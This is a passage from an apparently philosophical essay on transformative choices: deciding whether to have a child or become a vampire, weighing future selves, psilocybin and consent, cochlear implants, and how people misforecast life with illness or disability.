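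A longitudinal study, which follows the same people from before the birth until some years after, is better evidence because it compares each parent with their own earlier self. Lasting differences between parents and non-parents then matter much less. However, couples often have a child when their relationship is going well, so some of the happiness around the birth may come from the relationship. Such a study also measures the effect of children only on people who had them. In the imaginary town, it would correctly find a gain of one point, but that would be a badly wrong forecast for anyone who wasn't keen.

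Researchers can also ask parents whether they regret having children. Regret is different from low satisfaction, since a parent may have a miserable year and still be glad to have the child. But parents answer based on their current preferences, which the child has helped to form. Paul notes that some people seem to acquire preferences that make them value a life they would not have valued before. A low rate of regret would therefore be weak evidence that having a child was the better choice by parents' earlier preferences. Some parents may also hesitate to tell a researcher that they regret having a child.

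Even a perfectly accurate average can mislead an individual. In the earlier survey, 70 of 100 parents valued parenthood highly. Suppose that 60 of the 100 had wanted children beforehand, and that 54 of those 60 valued parenthood highly, compared with only 16 of the other 40. If Nadia has always wanted children, she has a 90% chance of valuing parenthood highly, and its expected utility is 9. If she has never wanted them, her chance is 40% and the expected utility is 4, which is less than the 5 she would get from remaining childless. If she relied on the overall figure of 70%, she would choose to have a child in either case.

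This helps with an example that Paul uses against relying on statistics. Anne has always believed that a child would make her miserable, but she has one because, according to the statistics, it will maximize her utility. Paul finds this bizarre, but Dougherty and colleagues think Anne has simply learned something new about what would satisfy her. Whether her decision is reasonable depends largely on whom the statistics describe. If they describe parents in general, Anne has ignored her best evidence, her own dread. If they describe people who felt the same dread and were happy as parents, she has good reason to reconsider. Sharadin makes a related point about imagining parenthood. Even if Anne imagines it inaccurately, her reaction shows her attitude, which may help predict how she would respond to being a parent.

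Paul replies that evidence detailed enough for this barely existed when she was writing. She also suspects that better evidence will help only to a limited extent, because working out which group you belong to requires self-knowledge that you can't have in advance. But Nadia needs only a reasonable estimate of the probability that she belongs to a given group, and the kindergarten teacher has a fair basis for one.

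Paul has a stronger argument when she says that the evidence may be too poor to give a probability at all. Dougherty and colleagues agree that this is a problem, and illustrate it with a case from Adam Elga. A stranger pulls three objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Some philosophers think we should respond to such evidence with a range of probabilities. If Nadia can say only that her chance of valuing parenthood highly is between 40% and 70%, then the expected utility of parenthood is between 4 and 7. Childlessness has a utility of 5, so the calculation doesn't settle what she should do.

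Dougherty and colleagues insist that this has nothing to do with transformative experience, since toothpaste is not transformative. That seems too strong. The evidence about parenthood is so hard to use partly because people without children cannot check what parents tell them against their own experience. If Nadia had stayed at a hotel herself, she could discount a friend's complaints about it.

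Even with perfect evidence about what each life would be like, a problem would remain. Suppose Nadia knows she would be happy either way, without a child because she would be free to pursue her own projects, and with one because she would watch her child grow up. She may have no preference between the two lives and still not value them equally. If she did value them equally, a small improvement to one, such as a slightly bigger flat, should make her prefer it, but it probably wouldn't. Calculating expected utility requires measuring both lives on a single scale, and her preferences may not provide one.

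### The authenticity objection

Paul has another objection to Pettigrew, which would apply even if the statistics were excellent. In her book, she writes that people want to choose authentically, "after assessing our preferences from our first-personal point of view". As Pettigrew explains it, her worry is that people who rely on data about others become alienated from their own decisions. Paul compares them to someone who obeys a moral code they have never made their own, or who goes along with a group whose values they don't share.

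Pettigrew thinks the comparison fails, and uses his 70% survey to show why. If Nadia learns that the people surveyed have had drastically different preferences from hers about everything else, she will stop relying on the survey. Their other preferences wouldn't matter to her if she were deferring to the majority, but they do matter because she is using the survey to find out about herself.

Dougherty and colleagues add that "first-personal" deliberation can mean either imagining an experience from the inside or deliberating with the aim of satisfying one's own desires. Authenticity plausibly requires the second, which people can do using statistics.

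These replies address the comparison to obedience, but they don't fully explain why relying on a forecast feels so strange. Suppose a matchmaker with an excellent record tells Nadia that she would be very happy married to a man she has never met. Most people would want to meet him first, partly because meeting him takes little effort and they would learn more. This reason for waiting doesn't count against the matchmaker's evidence, and it doesn't apply to parenthood, because nobody can meet their future child before deciding to have one. But people also want to marry someone they already love, and no forecast of later happiness would replace that. Similarly, someone might reasonably want to have a child out of a longing they already feel, and think that a 90% chance of being glad afterwards isn't the same.

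That is a reason to care about present desires as well as future satisfaction, but not to ignore evidence about the future or to treat imagination as the only acceptable way to predict it. It also raises the question of how much a person's future preferences should count if they differ from present ones. Pettigrew says he is unsure whether authenticity rules out deferring to your own later values or only to other people's.

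A later statement of Paul's view is easier to defend. Paul (2019) writes in *Reply to Symposiasts* that people facing a transformative experience cannot look within themselves to assess or forecast how they will respond, so they lack their usual internal guide. Nadia has lost something if she can't trust her imagination about the biggest decision of her life, but she can still rely on other evidence if it is good enough.

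### How much the experience matters

People may not always need to estimate what parenthood would be worth to them as an experience. Krishnamurthy describes someone who is one of the last two members of a dying culture and feels obliged to help it survive. That person could rationally have a child without considering how parenthood would feel. Paul accepts such cases but says they are unusual. Krishnamurthy replies that unusual decisions can still be rational, and that what remains of Paul's conclusion is much less surprising than it first appeared. It limits the grounds on which people can rationally choose to have a child, but does not rule out a rational choice.

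It isn't always clear what grounds a person has for choosing to become a parent. New Hampshire Public Radio quoted the writer Belkin, who said that people have children to create a family and to take part in a life from its start until they themselves die. The broadcaster took this to mean that people choose based on what they think having a child would be like. But Belkin's words could equally describe people who would want the relationship itself even if they expected it to be hard.

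Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, tried to measure how much the experience of parenthood matters to people. They accept that nobody can know its subjective value in advance, but they reject the assumption that this value plays the central role in the decision. By "central" they mean that it counts for at least as much as everything else combined.

In one example, a woman gives a weight of 40% to whether her partner wants a child, 35% to the cost and 25% to what having a child would be like. Her partner very much wants a child, and the financial considerations are evenly balanced. Leaving out what it would be like, having a child scores 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575, and not having one scores 0.175. If the experience counted as strongly as possible against having a child, it would add 0.25 to the score for not having one, bringing it to only 0.425. Nothing she could learn about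 the experience would change the result, so she can rationally choose to have a child without knowing what it will be like.

Reuter and Messerli asked participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to imagine deciding whether to have a child and to rate the importance of six considerations from 0 to 10. They analysed the answers of 53 participants who had no children. Discussing the decision with a partner got the highest average rating (8.66), followed by costs (8.26), consistency with other goals in life (7.85) and imagining what parenthood would feel like (7.68). The differences among these four were not statistically significant. The other two considerations were being happy to become a person with different preferences and reading about the pros and cons.

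Reuter and Messerli then divided each person's rating for a consideration by the total of that person's ratings. Imagining the experience had an average weight of 17%, far below the 50% that would make it central. They did not ask whether each consideration favoured or opposed having a child, so they used a computer program to go through all 32 possible combinations for the other five. On average, those five were enough to decide the matter in about 65% of the combinations, whatever the experience might be like. Reuter and Messerli conclude that people are likely to make rational decisions about parenthood.

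The experience's 17% weight is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who rated all six considerations equally would give each about 17%. Someone who rated the experience 10 and everything else 5 would give it only 29%. For it to reach 50% with a rating of 10, the other five would have to average 2. If the list had divided costs into housing, childcare and lost earnings, the experience's weight would probably have been even lower. The considerations also overlap, since many couples who discuss having a child presumably talk about what it would be like.

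The 65% is also fragile. If the other five considerations have equal weights and the experience has a weight of 16%, the five settle all 32 combinations. If the experience has a weight of 17%, they settle only 12, because it can overturn every three-to-two split. The participants' weights were not equal, so their results don't change this abruptly, but a small change in the ratings could still make a large difference. The program also treated all 32 combinations as equally likely, but people agonizing over whether to have a child probably have closely balanced reasons more often than this assumption implies.

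Reuter and Messerli disagree with Paul mainly over whether a weight limits how much the experience can matter. They assume that it does, so an experience with a weight of 25% can never contribute more than 0.25. Paul assumes no such limit. To the possibility that parenthood changes people's weights, Reuter and Messerli reply that the parents in their sample gave similar ratings, except that they put less emphasis on cost. But they asked those parents how important each consideration had been when they decided, so the ratings are weak evidence of what the parents came to care about afterwards.

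Still, the study makes it hard to accept that people usually decide whether to have children only by imagining what it would be like, since just one participant rated that consideration above all the others. The example of the woman also shows that someone can sometimes choose rationally without knowing what an experience will be like, as long as there is some limit to how good or bad it could be.

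### Choosing to find out

Paul thinks that people should still try to choose rationally. In her book, she suggests that they base the choice on what she calls revelation, the discovery of what a new life is like and of the preferences that come with it. Nadia would ask whether she wants to find out what being a mother is like and who she would become, rather than whether she would enjoy it. If she would rather keep the life and preferences she has, she can rationally choose not to find out.

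Like the traveller at the durian stall, Nadia can judge how much she cares about this discovery before she makes it. But Paul's reasoning makes this solution hard to apply to parenthood. If, as Paul argues, the experience of having a child might outweigh the wish for descendants, it might outweigh the value of a discovery too. If curiosity is worth 2 to Nadia and being a mother might be worth −20, she still has to ask how likely the −20 is. Paul could reply that someone who chooses for the sake of revelation is no longer trying to get the best experience. But someone who chooses for the sake of an heir, or to keep a culture alive, could say the same, and revelation would then be one reason among many.

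Revelation is a more plausible reason to taste durian, where the worst outcome is an unpleasant evening, than to have a child. It also doesn't seem to be why most people have children. In Reuter and Messerli's study, being happy to become a different sort of person ranked below the top four considerations in deciding whether to become a parent, though it ranked first for becoming a vampire. Parents often want a second child even though they already know what having a child is like. And a father who had his daughter mainly to find out what parenthood was like would know a good deal about it by her first birthday, but he would still have to look after her for at least seventeen more years.

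## Becoming a vampire

Prospective parents don't know what parenthood is like, and it may change what they want. Paul's best-known example, the choice to become a vampire, makes it easier to examine changes in preferences on their own.

Paul imagines Dracula appearing at midnight with a one-time offer to make you a vampire. You have already toured castles in Romania and talked to his followers, who are charming and think the choice is easy. A friend you text for advice turns out to be a vampire. He found the thought of drinking blood disgusting but went ahead anyway, and is sure you will be happy too. In *The Transformative Experience*, a talk for the website Edge, Paul makes the offer harder to refuse. The vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals, and all your friends and relatives have become vampires and recommend it.

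Paul uses the case mainly to argue that nobody can know beforehand what being a vampire is like. But the choice would be puzzling even if people could know this. Suppose Dracula offers to turn a gardener called Marta into a vampire, and she has perfect evidence that she would be glad afterward, as every vampire is. She may still want to refuse, because she loves daylight and her garden, and as a vampire she would care about neither.

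Paul's advice to choose for the sake of discovery is little help to Marta. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, points out that people who said they had become vampires to find out how it felt would usually sound frivolous. Marta also already knows that she would be glad, but she is unsure whether that gladness should count.

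### What the vampires' approval is worth

The vampires' gladness is a case of later endorsement, in which a person approves of the change that gave them their present preferences. Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) gives a more ordinary example. A man puts off having children because he doesn't want to become boring, like his friends who are parents. Eventually he has a child, becomes just as boring as they are, and is happy. His happiness might mean that he was wrong to hesitate, but it might also be exactly what he was afraid of.

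Approval is evidence that a change was good only if approval would have been less likely after a bad change. Suppose Marta thinks there is a 40% chance that becoming a vampire would be good for her, by some standard other than the vampires' own approval. She will approve of it afterwards either way, because the bite will make her approve even if the change is bad for her. The vampires' approval is therefore no evidence that it would be good for her, and she should still think the chance is 40%. The durian seller's customer had better evidence, because her companion would probably have complained about the fruit if the customer was going to dislike it.

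Happy vampires' reports would be better evidence if some vampires were unhappy. If one in five vampires for whom the change was bad came to regret it, hearing that a similar friend was glad would raise Marta's probability that the change would be good for her from 40% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8), or about 45%. She could also ask the vampires for their reasons. People who learned to read as adults are glad they did, and although reading has changed what they want, they can point to benefits they already cared about, such as understanding a letter from the hospital. Paul's vampire friend says only that you have to become a vampire to understand its value. Paul wonders whether Dracula's bite "twists" the desires of the people who recommend it.

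The same weakness affects nudges that change the people they steer. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, traces this worry to Paul and Sunstein. Critics sometimes raise a similar suspicion about people who are content with a disability, though it may be much less fair in that case.

Even sincere and entirely predictable later approval can be a bad reason to act. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) adapts a case from Elizabeth Harman. Deborah wants a baby and has a virus that will clear up in three months. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. She knows that she would love this child and, looking back, would not swap them for the healthy child she could have had by waiting. She should obviously wait, even though she would later be glad if she hadn't.

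Pettigrew thinks that people who reason "I'll be glad I did it" are making the wrong comparison. To see why, suppose that Marta values the two lives as follows, with numbers invented for the purpose:

| | By her preferences as a human | By her preferences as a vampire |
|---|---|---|
| Stay human | 10 | 2 |
| Become a vampire | 1 | 9 |

The vampires' approval consists in valuing vampire life, at 9, more than human life, at 2. But if Marta stays human, she will never value human life at only 2, and as a human she values it at 10.

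### Judging each life from the inside

Krister Bykvist defended a view of this kind in an earlier paper, *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006). His example is someone who will wish they were single if they marry, and married if they don't. Bykvist argues that prudence depends on how you feel about a life while you are leading it, and that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant. For Marta, that means comparing the 10 with the 9, so she should stay human. If her vampire self would value its life at 11 instead, she should accept Dracula's offer.

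Pettigrew's example of two pills supports Bykvist here. Pill A makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more. Pill B makes you hate both, but hate the chocolate slightly less. A cafeteria serves pill A with the sorbet and pill B with the chocolate. You should choose pill A, even though you will then eat your sorbet wishing it were chocolate. So regret can be as poor a guide as approval, if it reflects only which option the changed person prefers.

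However, Bykvist's view seems to make it too easy to give up what you care about. Imagine an activist living under an oppressive government. If she spends her life opposing it, she will make the country somewhat better and value the result at 6. If she could instead train herself to love the country as it is, she would value it at 18. Judged from the inside, as Bykvist proposes, the second life is much better, and it makes no difference that the idea appals her now.

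Bykvist could reply that he is writing about prudence, meaning what is best for the person herself. The activist may have a moral duty to keep fighting even if she would be better off content. That is a fair answer about the activist, but other cases involve no moral duty. A poet might be offered a pill that would make her blissfully happy watching advertisements. She would wrong nobody by taking it, yet most people would think that her present love of poetry gives her some reason to refuse.

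### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew wants to give that present love some weight without ignoring the future. He came to the problem through his own decision about whether to adopt a child, which he struggled with for over a decade. The young Russian could have used Pettigrew's method of weighing a person's selves, in which the present self is like a chief executive who decides on behalf of them all. It relies on its own beliefs about what is likely to happen, but weighs the other selves' preferences along with its own.

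In the simplest version, Marta lets both of her selves judge both lives. She gives her present self a weight *w* and her vampire self the rest:

- Staying human: 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 8*w*
- Becoming a vampire: 1*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 8*w*

The two totals are equal when *w* is 7/16, or about 0.44. If Marta gives her present self more weight than that, she should stay human, and if she gives it less, she should let Dracula bite her.

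Pettigrew's own rule is different in an important way, because he counts only the selves who would exist in each outcome. If Marta stays human, no vampire will ever be around to rate her life at 2. Assuming that she would go on valuing human life at 10, staying human scores 10 whatever the weights are. Becoming a vampire still scores 9 − 8*w*, because her present self exists in that outcome too and dislikes it. She should therefore stay human whatever *w* is. (For someone like the young Russian, if his ideals would fade whatever he did with the money, the later preferences would count on both sides.)

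The weights matter again if the vampire would value her new life more, say at 19. Becoming a vampire then scores 19 − 18*w*, which is more than 10 whenever *w* is below one half. In a similar example from Pettigrew, a woman called Aneri is choosing between two jobs. She values being a conservation officer at 5 and being a police officer at 3, but police work tends to make people value conformity, and after training she would value the job at 10. By his rule, she should join the police if her present self's weight is below 5/7.

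Pettigrew's rule can also give different answers depending on how finely a person describes the outcomes. In one example, he is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If he describes the outcome only as becoming Sophie's parent, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he also specifies whether she turns out to be an introvert or an extrovert, adopting scores 0, because what his later selves want depends on what they have learned about her. To avoid this problem, he proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of his selves would ever care about.

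Marta couldn't describe the outcomes of becoming a vampire in the detail the rule requires, even if she knew exactly how glad she would be. Vampires have senses she lacks, and may care about things she has no concept of. Pettigrew answered Paul about parenthood by giving each possible utility a probability, but doing that wouldn't give Marta the missing concepts.

### One scale for both selves

These calculations all assume that a 9 for the vampire means as much as a 9 for Marta. Utilities, like temperatures, can be measured on many scales, and averaging two selves on different scales is like averaging Celsius with Fahrenheit. Suppose we multiply both of the vampire's numbers by ten, giving 20 and 90. She still prefers the same life and would accept the same gambles. But in the simple version of the calculation, the totals are now equal when *w* is 70/79, or about 0.89, instead of 0.44.

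The zero point matters as well. Adding 3 to both of the vampire's original numbers also leaves her preferences unchanged. But under Pettigrew's rule, becoming a vampire now scores 12 − 11*w*, which is more than 10 if *w* is below 2/11. With the original numbers, no weight produces that result.

One way to fix the scale is to give everyone's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Pettigrew rejects this because of people like Michael, who keeps imaging worse tortures. Each new torture becomes his 0 and raises the utility of everything else, so his lemon ice cream becomes more valuable only because he has imagined something worse. The economist John Harsanyi suggested using empathy instead, by asking yourself whether you would rather be one person in one situation or another person in another. But this requires Marta to see things as a vampire does, which Paul says she cannot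 do.

Pettigrew prefers to compare differences in value. After the change, Marta might judge that she values the night more than she used to, and that the increase is as large as the gap she once felt between a job she loved and one she merely liked. Two judgements like that are enough to put the values of both selves on one scale. This is less demanding than measuring from scratch how strongly she desires something, and a vampire who remembers being human may well be able to do it. But Marta has to decide before she becomes one. She could ask her vampire friends to make the comparison for her, if she trusts them to remember accurately how much they used to love the sun.

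### How much weight the vampire deserves

Pettigrew bases his weights on Parfit's idea that we have reason to care more about the selves we are more closely connected to. A future self deserves more weight if it will share more of the present self's memories, beliefs and desires. Past selves can count too. Blandine spent years preparing for a life in music, then suddenly lost interest and wanted to study physics. Pettigrew thinks she may give some weight to her old ambition, because her earlier self gave up time with friends to study and she now benefits from that sacrifice.

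He has a good reason not to weight all selves equally. If the activist values her country at 2 as it is, and her past, present and future selves each get a third of the weight, training herself to love it scores (2 + 2 + 18) / 3, or about 7.3, which is more than the 6 she would get from improving it. Weighting by closeness can prevent this result because her future self counts for less the more the change would alter her desires. That self then can't determine the decision just by wanting something intensely.

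Weighting values by their closeness to a person's current ones protects bad values as well as good ones. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, shows this by reversing one of Pettigrew's examples. Fernando can commit now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that once retired he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Judged by closeness, he should commit, which seems right. Fernanda currently wants to commit the money to portraits, but knows that she will later want to give it to charity. Judged by closeness, she should choose the portraits, but it would be at least as reasonable to give more weight to her later, better values.

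Burri acknowledges that Pettigrew could add moral quality to the considerations that affect the weights. But then there are many considerations and no rule for balancing them, and his theory requires only that the weights add up to one. Burri concludes that the theory offers limited practical guidance, though she doubts that any decision theory could do much better.

Her objection is hard to answer in Marta's case because weights of 0.4 and 0.6 could lead Marta to opposite decisions, and neither weight is plainly unreasonable.

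Vampires are also immortal, which Pettigrew's theory doesn't yet cover because he assumes, for simplicity, that every outcome contains the same number of selves. If each year of Marta's life counted equally, her forty years as a human would have very little weight compared with thousands of years as a vampire.

### Decisions too big for decision theory

Ullmann-Margalit would not have been surprised that the weights are so hard to justify. In *Big Decisions*, she compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Some decisions are too small for decision theory. The Oxford University Press blog (2021) gives the example of a shopper facing identical boxes of corn flakes, who would be silly to deliberate and should just pick one.

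Ullmann-Margalit uses the word "opting" for a big decision that a person makes knowingly, that transforms them and cannot be reversed, and that leaves them haunted by the option they turned down. She distinguishes it from drifting, in which someone ends up with a new life through many small steps. If Marta opts to become a vampire, she will reason from different desires afterward than she did when she chose. Ullmann-Margalit concludes that the ordinary standards of rational choice don't apply to opting.

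This goes too far if it covers every big decision. Given the numbers in her table, Marta should stay human under Pettigrew's rule whatever weights she uses. And if both her selves preferred the same life and would be happier in it, she wouldn't need to choose between their points of view. Ullmann-Margalit could reply that these are the easy cases. When the result depends on the weights, Marta has to decide whose preferences to favour before she can calculate an answer, and she was already stuck on that decision.

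### Growing into new values

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks it is a mistake to look for a single moment of decision. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes people who work towards values they only partly grasp. One example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music. Symphonies bore her now, so she can't be listening for enjoyment, and she isn't doing it just for the grade. She has a dim sense that the music has something good in it, and she expects her reason for listening to look inadequate once she understands the music better. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic".

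On this account, the later self has some authority because it understands the value that the earlier self was trying to appreciate. This is a reason to trust the music lover's approval more than the vampires'. She came to love music by listening, comparing performances and arguing with her teacher, and she could have given up at any point.

But Dracula's offer leaves no room for aspiration, since one bite changes Marta all at once. She could spend years learning to love the night before she accepted, but that would be a different choice from the one she faces. Aspiration also resembles some kinds of indoctrination. A recruit to a cult may begin with a dim sense that its members have found something, study hard, and end up sure that he was right. Callard can answer that an aspirant comes to see a value that is really there, whereas the recruit only comes to believe in one. That difference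 is real, but at the start neither of them understands enough to tell which of the two they are. It helps if they can still talk to outsiders and leave, which music students can do more easily than members of cults.

### Psilocybin

Some drugs may change people's outlook almost as abruptly as Dracula does, though far less drastically. In 2006, Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published a study of psilocybin, the hallucinogen in magic mushrooms. None of their 36 volunteers had taken a hallucinogen before, and all took part in religious or spiritual activities. Thirty had two sessions two months apart, one with a high dose of psilocybin and one with the stimulant methylphenidate (Ritalin). Neither they nor the staff knew which drug they were getting. The other six took methylphenidate twice and then psilocybin openly, which made the design harder to guess.

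Two months after taking psilocybin, 67% of the volunteers rated the session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives, comparable to the birth of a first child or the death of a parent. At fourteen months, 58% still did, though about 30% had felt strong or extreme fear at some point during the session.

These ratings are a form of later endorsement and have the same weakness as the vampires' approval. People would rate a drug highly if it made them find everything more meaningful, whether or not it had done them any good. The researchers partly addressed this by questioning the volunteers' friends, relatives and colleagues, who hadn't taken the drug and who reported small positive changes in the volunteers' attitudes and behaviour. That is better evidence, although these observers may have known about the session and expected to see a difference.

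There is some evidence that personality changes after taking psilocybin. Katherine MacLean, Matthew Johnson and Griffiths (2011) combined data from 52 volunteers and looked at openness, a trait that includes curiosity, imagination and interest in art. Openness rose in the 30 who had a full mystical experience during their session, and was still higher more than a year later. The other 22 showed no such rise. But researchers can't randomly assign people to have a mystical experience, so the two groups may have differed from the start. In a later trial, Brandon Weiss and colleagues (2024) compared psilocybin with escitalopram, a common antidepressant, in 59 people with depression. Personality changed in both groups, with no significant difference between them, so some of the change may come from recovering from depression.

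The findings about belief are mixed. Christopher Timmermann and colleagues (2021) surveyed people before and after they attended psychedelic ceremonies and found that they had moved away from the view that everything is physical. Much of the shift remained six months later. However, the participants had chosen to attend, and the study had no comparison group. Sandeep Nayak and colleagues followed people who took psilocybin on their own initiative and found no overall change in whether they were atheists or believers.

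### Consenting to be changed

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before treatment, which means the patient must understand the treatment, its risks and the alternatives. In *Ethics and Ego Dissolution*, William Smith and Dominic Sisti (2021) argue that psilocybin needs a more thorough consent process than most drugs, partly because it may change a patient's personality or values and partly because the experience is hard to describe. A sceptic could go further and use Paul's argument to claim that informed consent is impossible, since patients can't know what they are agreeing to.

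Valid consent can't require knowing what an outcome will feel like, because surgeons can get valid consent to an amputation from people who don't know what losing a leg is like. In *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* (2024), Villiger argues that patients with depression know they want to escape their condition and can understand that the treatment is an effective way to do so. They can therefore make a choice that fits their values, even if they can't imagine the experience.

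Villiger's reply works best when the patient sought the change. A committed atheist who agrees to treatment for depression wants to stop being depressed, and may be horrified by the idea of becoming religious. Her doctor should tell her that some people report such changes and that nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely they are. She can then decide whether relief is worth the risk. If she does become religious, she will probably be glad of it, but her doctor shouldn't use that to reassure her beforehand.

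## Gaining a sense or living with a disability

Some people really can choose whether to gain a new sense. In *Transformative Experience*, Paul discusses cochlear implants, which give many deaf people access to sound. An adult who was born deaf can't know what hearing is like before the operation, and may want different things from life afterwards. Parents often have to choose for a baby, even though hearing parents don't know what it is like to grow up deaf and parents who have always been deaf don't know what it is like to hear.

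In a cochlear implant, a microphone worn near the ear picks up sound, a processor turns it into electrical signals, and electrodes in the inner ear pass the signals to the auditory nerve. Users don't hear as people with ordinary hearing do, and they are deaf again when they switch the device off. Some children with implants learn to speak and follow conversation well, usually after years of practice, while others never understand speech well enough to rely on it.

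Victoria Manning, whose story appears in The Story Collider's *Best of Story Collider* (2025), has been deaf since she was four. She came to value being deaf through her time in New Zealand's Deaf community (the capital D often refers to people who share a sign language and a culture) and at Gallaudet, a university for deaf students in the United States. When she decided to get an implant, she feared losing her identity as a deaf person. She had presumably heard sounds as a small child, so her case shows that personal transformation can be frightening even when the new experience isn't wholly new.

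The decision itself may also change someone. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang distinguishes choices that lead to a transforming event from choices that transform a person through the act of choosing. A Deaf woman who has always seen implants as a rejection of her community may feel like a different person once she agrees to one, before she hears anything.

### Choosing for a child

Parents can't leave the decision about a cochlear implant until their child is old enough to make it, because waiting also has lasting effects. Children who get an implant after about the age of three tend to have poorer hearing and speech. Hearing parents usually want their child to be able to talk with relatives, hear traffic and have a wide choice of schools and jobs. There is evidence that implants improve children's language, school results and employment prospects.

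Many hearing people are surprised that anyone objects to cochlear implants. Robert Sparrow recounts in *Defending Deaf Culture* that Deaf people protested against them throughout the 1980s and early 1990s, especially against giving them to young children who had no say. The protesters rejected the idea that deafness needs a cure. In their view, a deaf child can grow up in a community with its own language, and many of the disadvantages of being deaf come from how hearing people run schools and workplaces. In Electric Literature's *What Was Lost When My Daughter Gained Sound*, a mother who chose an implant for her daughter remembers passing Deaf protesters in Washington. She also describes a sign-language word for the implant, made with two bent fingers at the head, which looks to her much like a deadly bite.

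The protesters are right that evidence about children's prospects depends on the society they live in. If more people could sign, a deaf child would lose less by not having an implant. But parents have to choose for a child who will grow up in the society that exists now. The implant also may not work well. If parents put off sign language while waiting for speech that never comes, their child may have no fluent language during the years when children learn one most easily. Teaching the child to sign as well reduces this risk and makes the choice less stark than the protests might suggest.

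Suppose a couple's deaf daughter would be happy with or without a cochlear implant. If she grows up with one, she will value that life at 8 and a signing life without one at 4. If she grows up signing without an implant, she will value the signing life at 8 and the life with an implant at 4. Her later endorsement can't help her parents choose, because she will approve of whichever choice they make. Bykvist's method has them compare 8 with 8, which is a tie. Pettigrew's weights depend on how closely a future self resembles the present one, but a baby has hardly any preferences for her future selves to share, so the weights give her parents little guidance.

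Her parents could rely on their own ideas about which life is better, but Deaf and hearing parents will often disagree about that. Evidence about how such lives go would be a better basis for their decision. Hearing parents who imagine silence and loneliness, for example, may be wrong to expect that their daughter would value a signing life at only 3.

### Predicting life with a disability

Psychologists use the term "affective forecasting" for predicting how one will feel in a future situation. People tend to overestimate how strongly they will react to events, good or bad, and how long the feelings will last.

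One proposed reason is that people focus on the part of life that would change and forget the rest. A sighted person who imagines being blind thinks about never seeing her children's faces, but not about the radio, dinner with friends or arguments with her brother. Another is that people fail to foresee how much they will adapt. After ten years, a blind person has learned to get around and has probably stopped thinking about blindness for much of the day. In a lecture on health, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2008) also argued that sighted people express fear when they tell researchers what they would give up to avoid blindness.

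Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, compared people's forecasts with patients' actual moods. Haemodialysis patients have kidneys that no longer work, so a machine filters their blood, usually for about three hours three times a week. They must also follow a strict diet. The researchers matched 49 patients with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. Everyone carried a handheld computer for a week. Most computers beeped at a random moment in every 90-minute period, and participants then recorded their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). At the end, they estimated their average mood in various circumstances.

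| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Mood recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Estimate for a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Estimate for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Estimate for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | – |

The difference in recorded mood between dialysis patients and healthy people was not statistically significant, although a study of this size could easily have missed a real difference of 0.2. Healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by about 1.05, from 0.67 to −0.38, which is eight times the difference in recorded mood.

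The patients also overestimated how good their mood would have been if their kidneys had never failed. They estimated an average of 1.16, while healthy people recorded 0.83. So someone can live with a condition for years and still misjudge how it has affected their mood.

Only 35% of the patients whom the researchers approached agreed to take part, and these might have been the cheerful ones. But patients who declined gave their average mood as 0.74 on a questionnaire, which makes this less likely. Patients might also exaggerate how well they are doing, or call a mood "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe a test of each possibility:

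- Researchers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease, telling half of them that the call came from their clinic and the other half that it came from a university surveying local people. Both groups reported the same satisfaction with life, so patients don't seem to put on a brave face for their doctors.
- People with diabetes or emphysema rated their own illness alongside 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia. If they had become more generous in how they used the scale, they would have given the other circumstances higher ratings than healthy people did. They didn't.

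Loewenstein and Ubel also report some evidence that neglecting adaptation causes part of the error. They asked people to consider whether their feelings about good and bad events in their own lives had faded faster than they expected. Afterwards, people rated the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg higher. Riis and colleagues mention earlier studies that cast doubt on the other explanation, that people focus too much on what would change.

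### How far people adapt

Locked-in syndrome is much harsher than kidney failure. It usually follows a brainstem stroke and leaves a person conscious but paralysed and unable to speak. Many patients can communicate only by moving their eyes or blinking. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French patients' association. Patients rated their well-being from −5, as bad as the worst period of their lives, to +5, as good as the best period before they became ill. Of the 65 who gave usable answers, 47 rated themselves at 0 or above, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

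Bruno and colleagues call the larger group a happy majority. Whether most members of the association were happy is less certain, because 103 of the 168 gave no usable answer. The share of happy members could be anywhere from 28%, if all of those 103 were unhappy, to 89%, if all were happy. Unhappy people may well have been less likely to reply. Most of the 65 who gave usable answers had recovered some movement, and those who depended on a helper to answer may have wanted to please that helper. Patients who had been locked in for longer were happier, which could be because people adapt over time or because unhappy patients die sooner.

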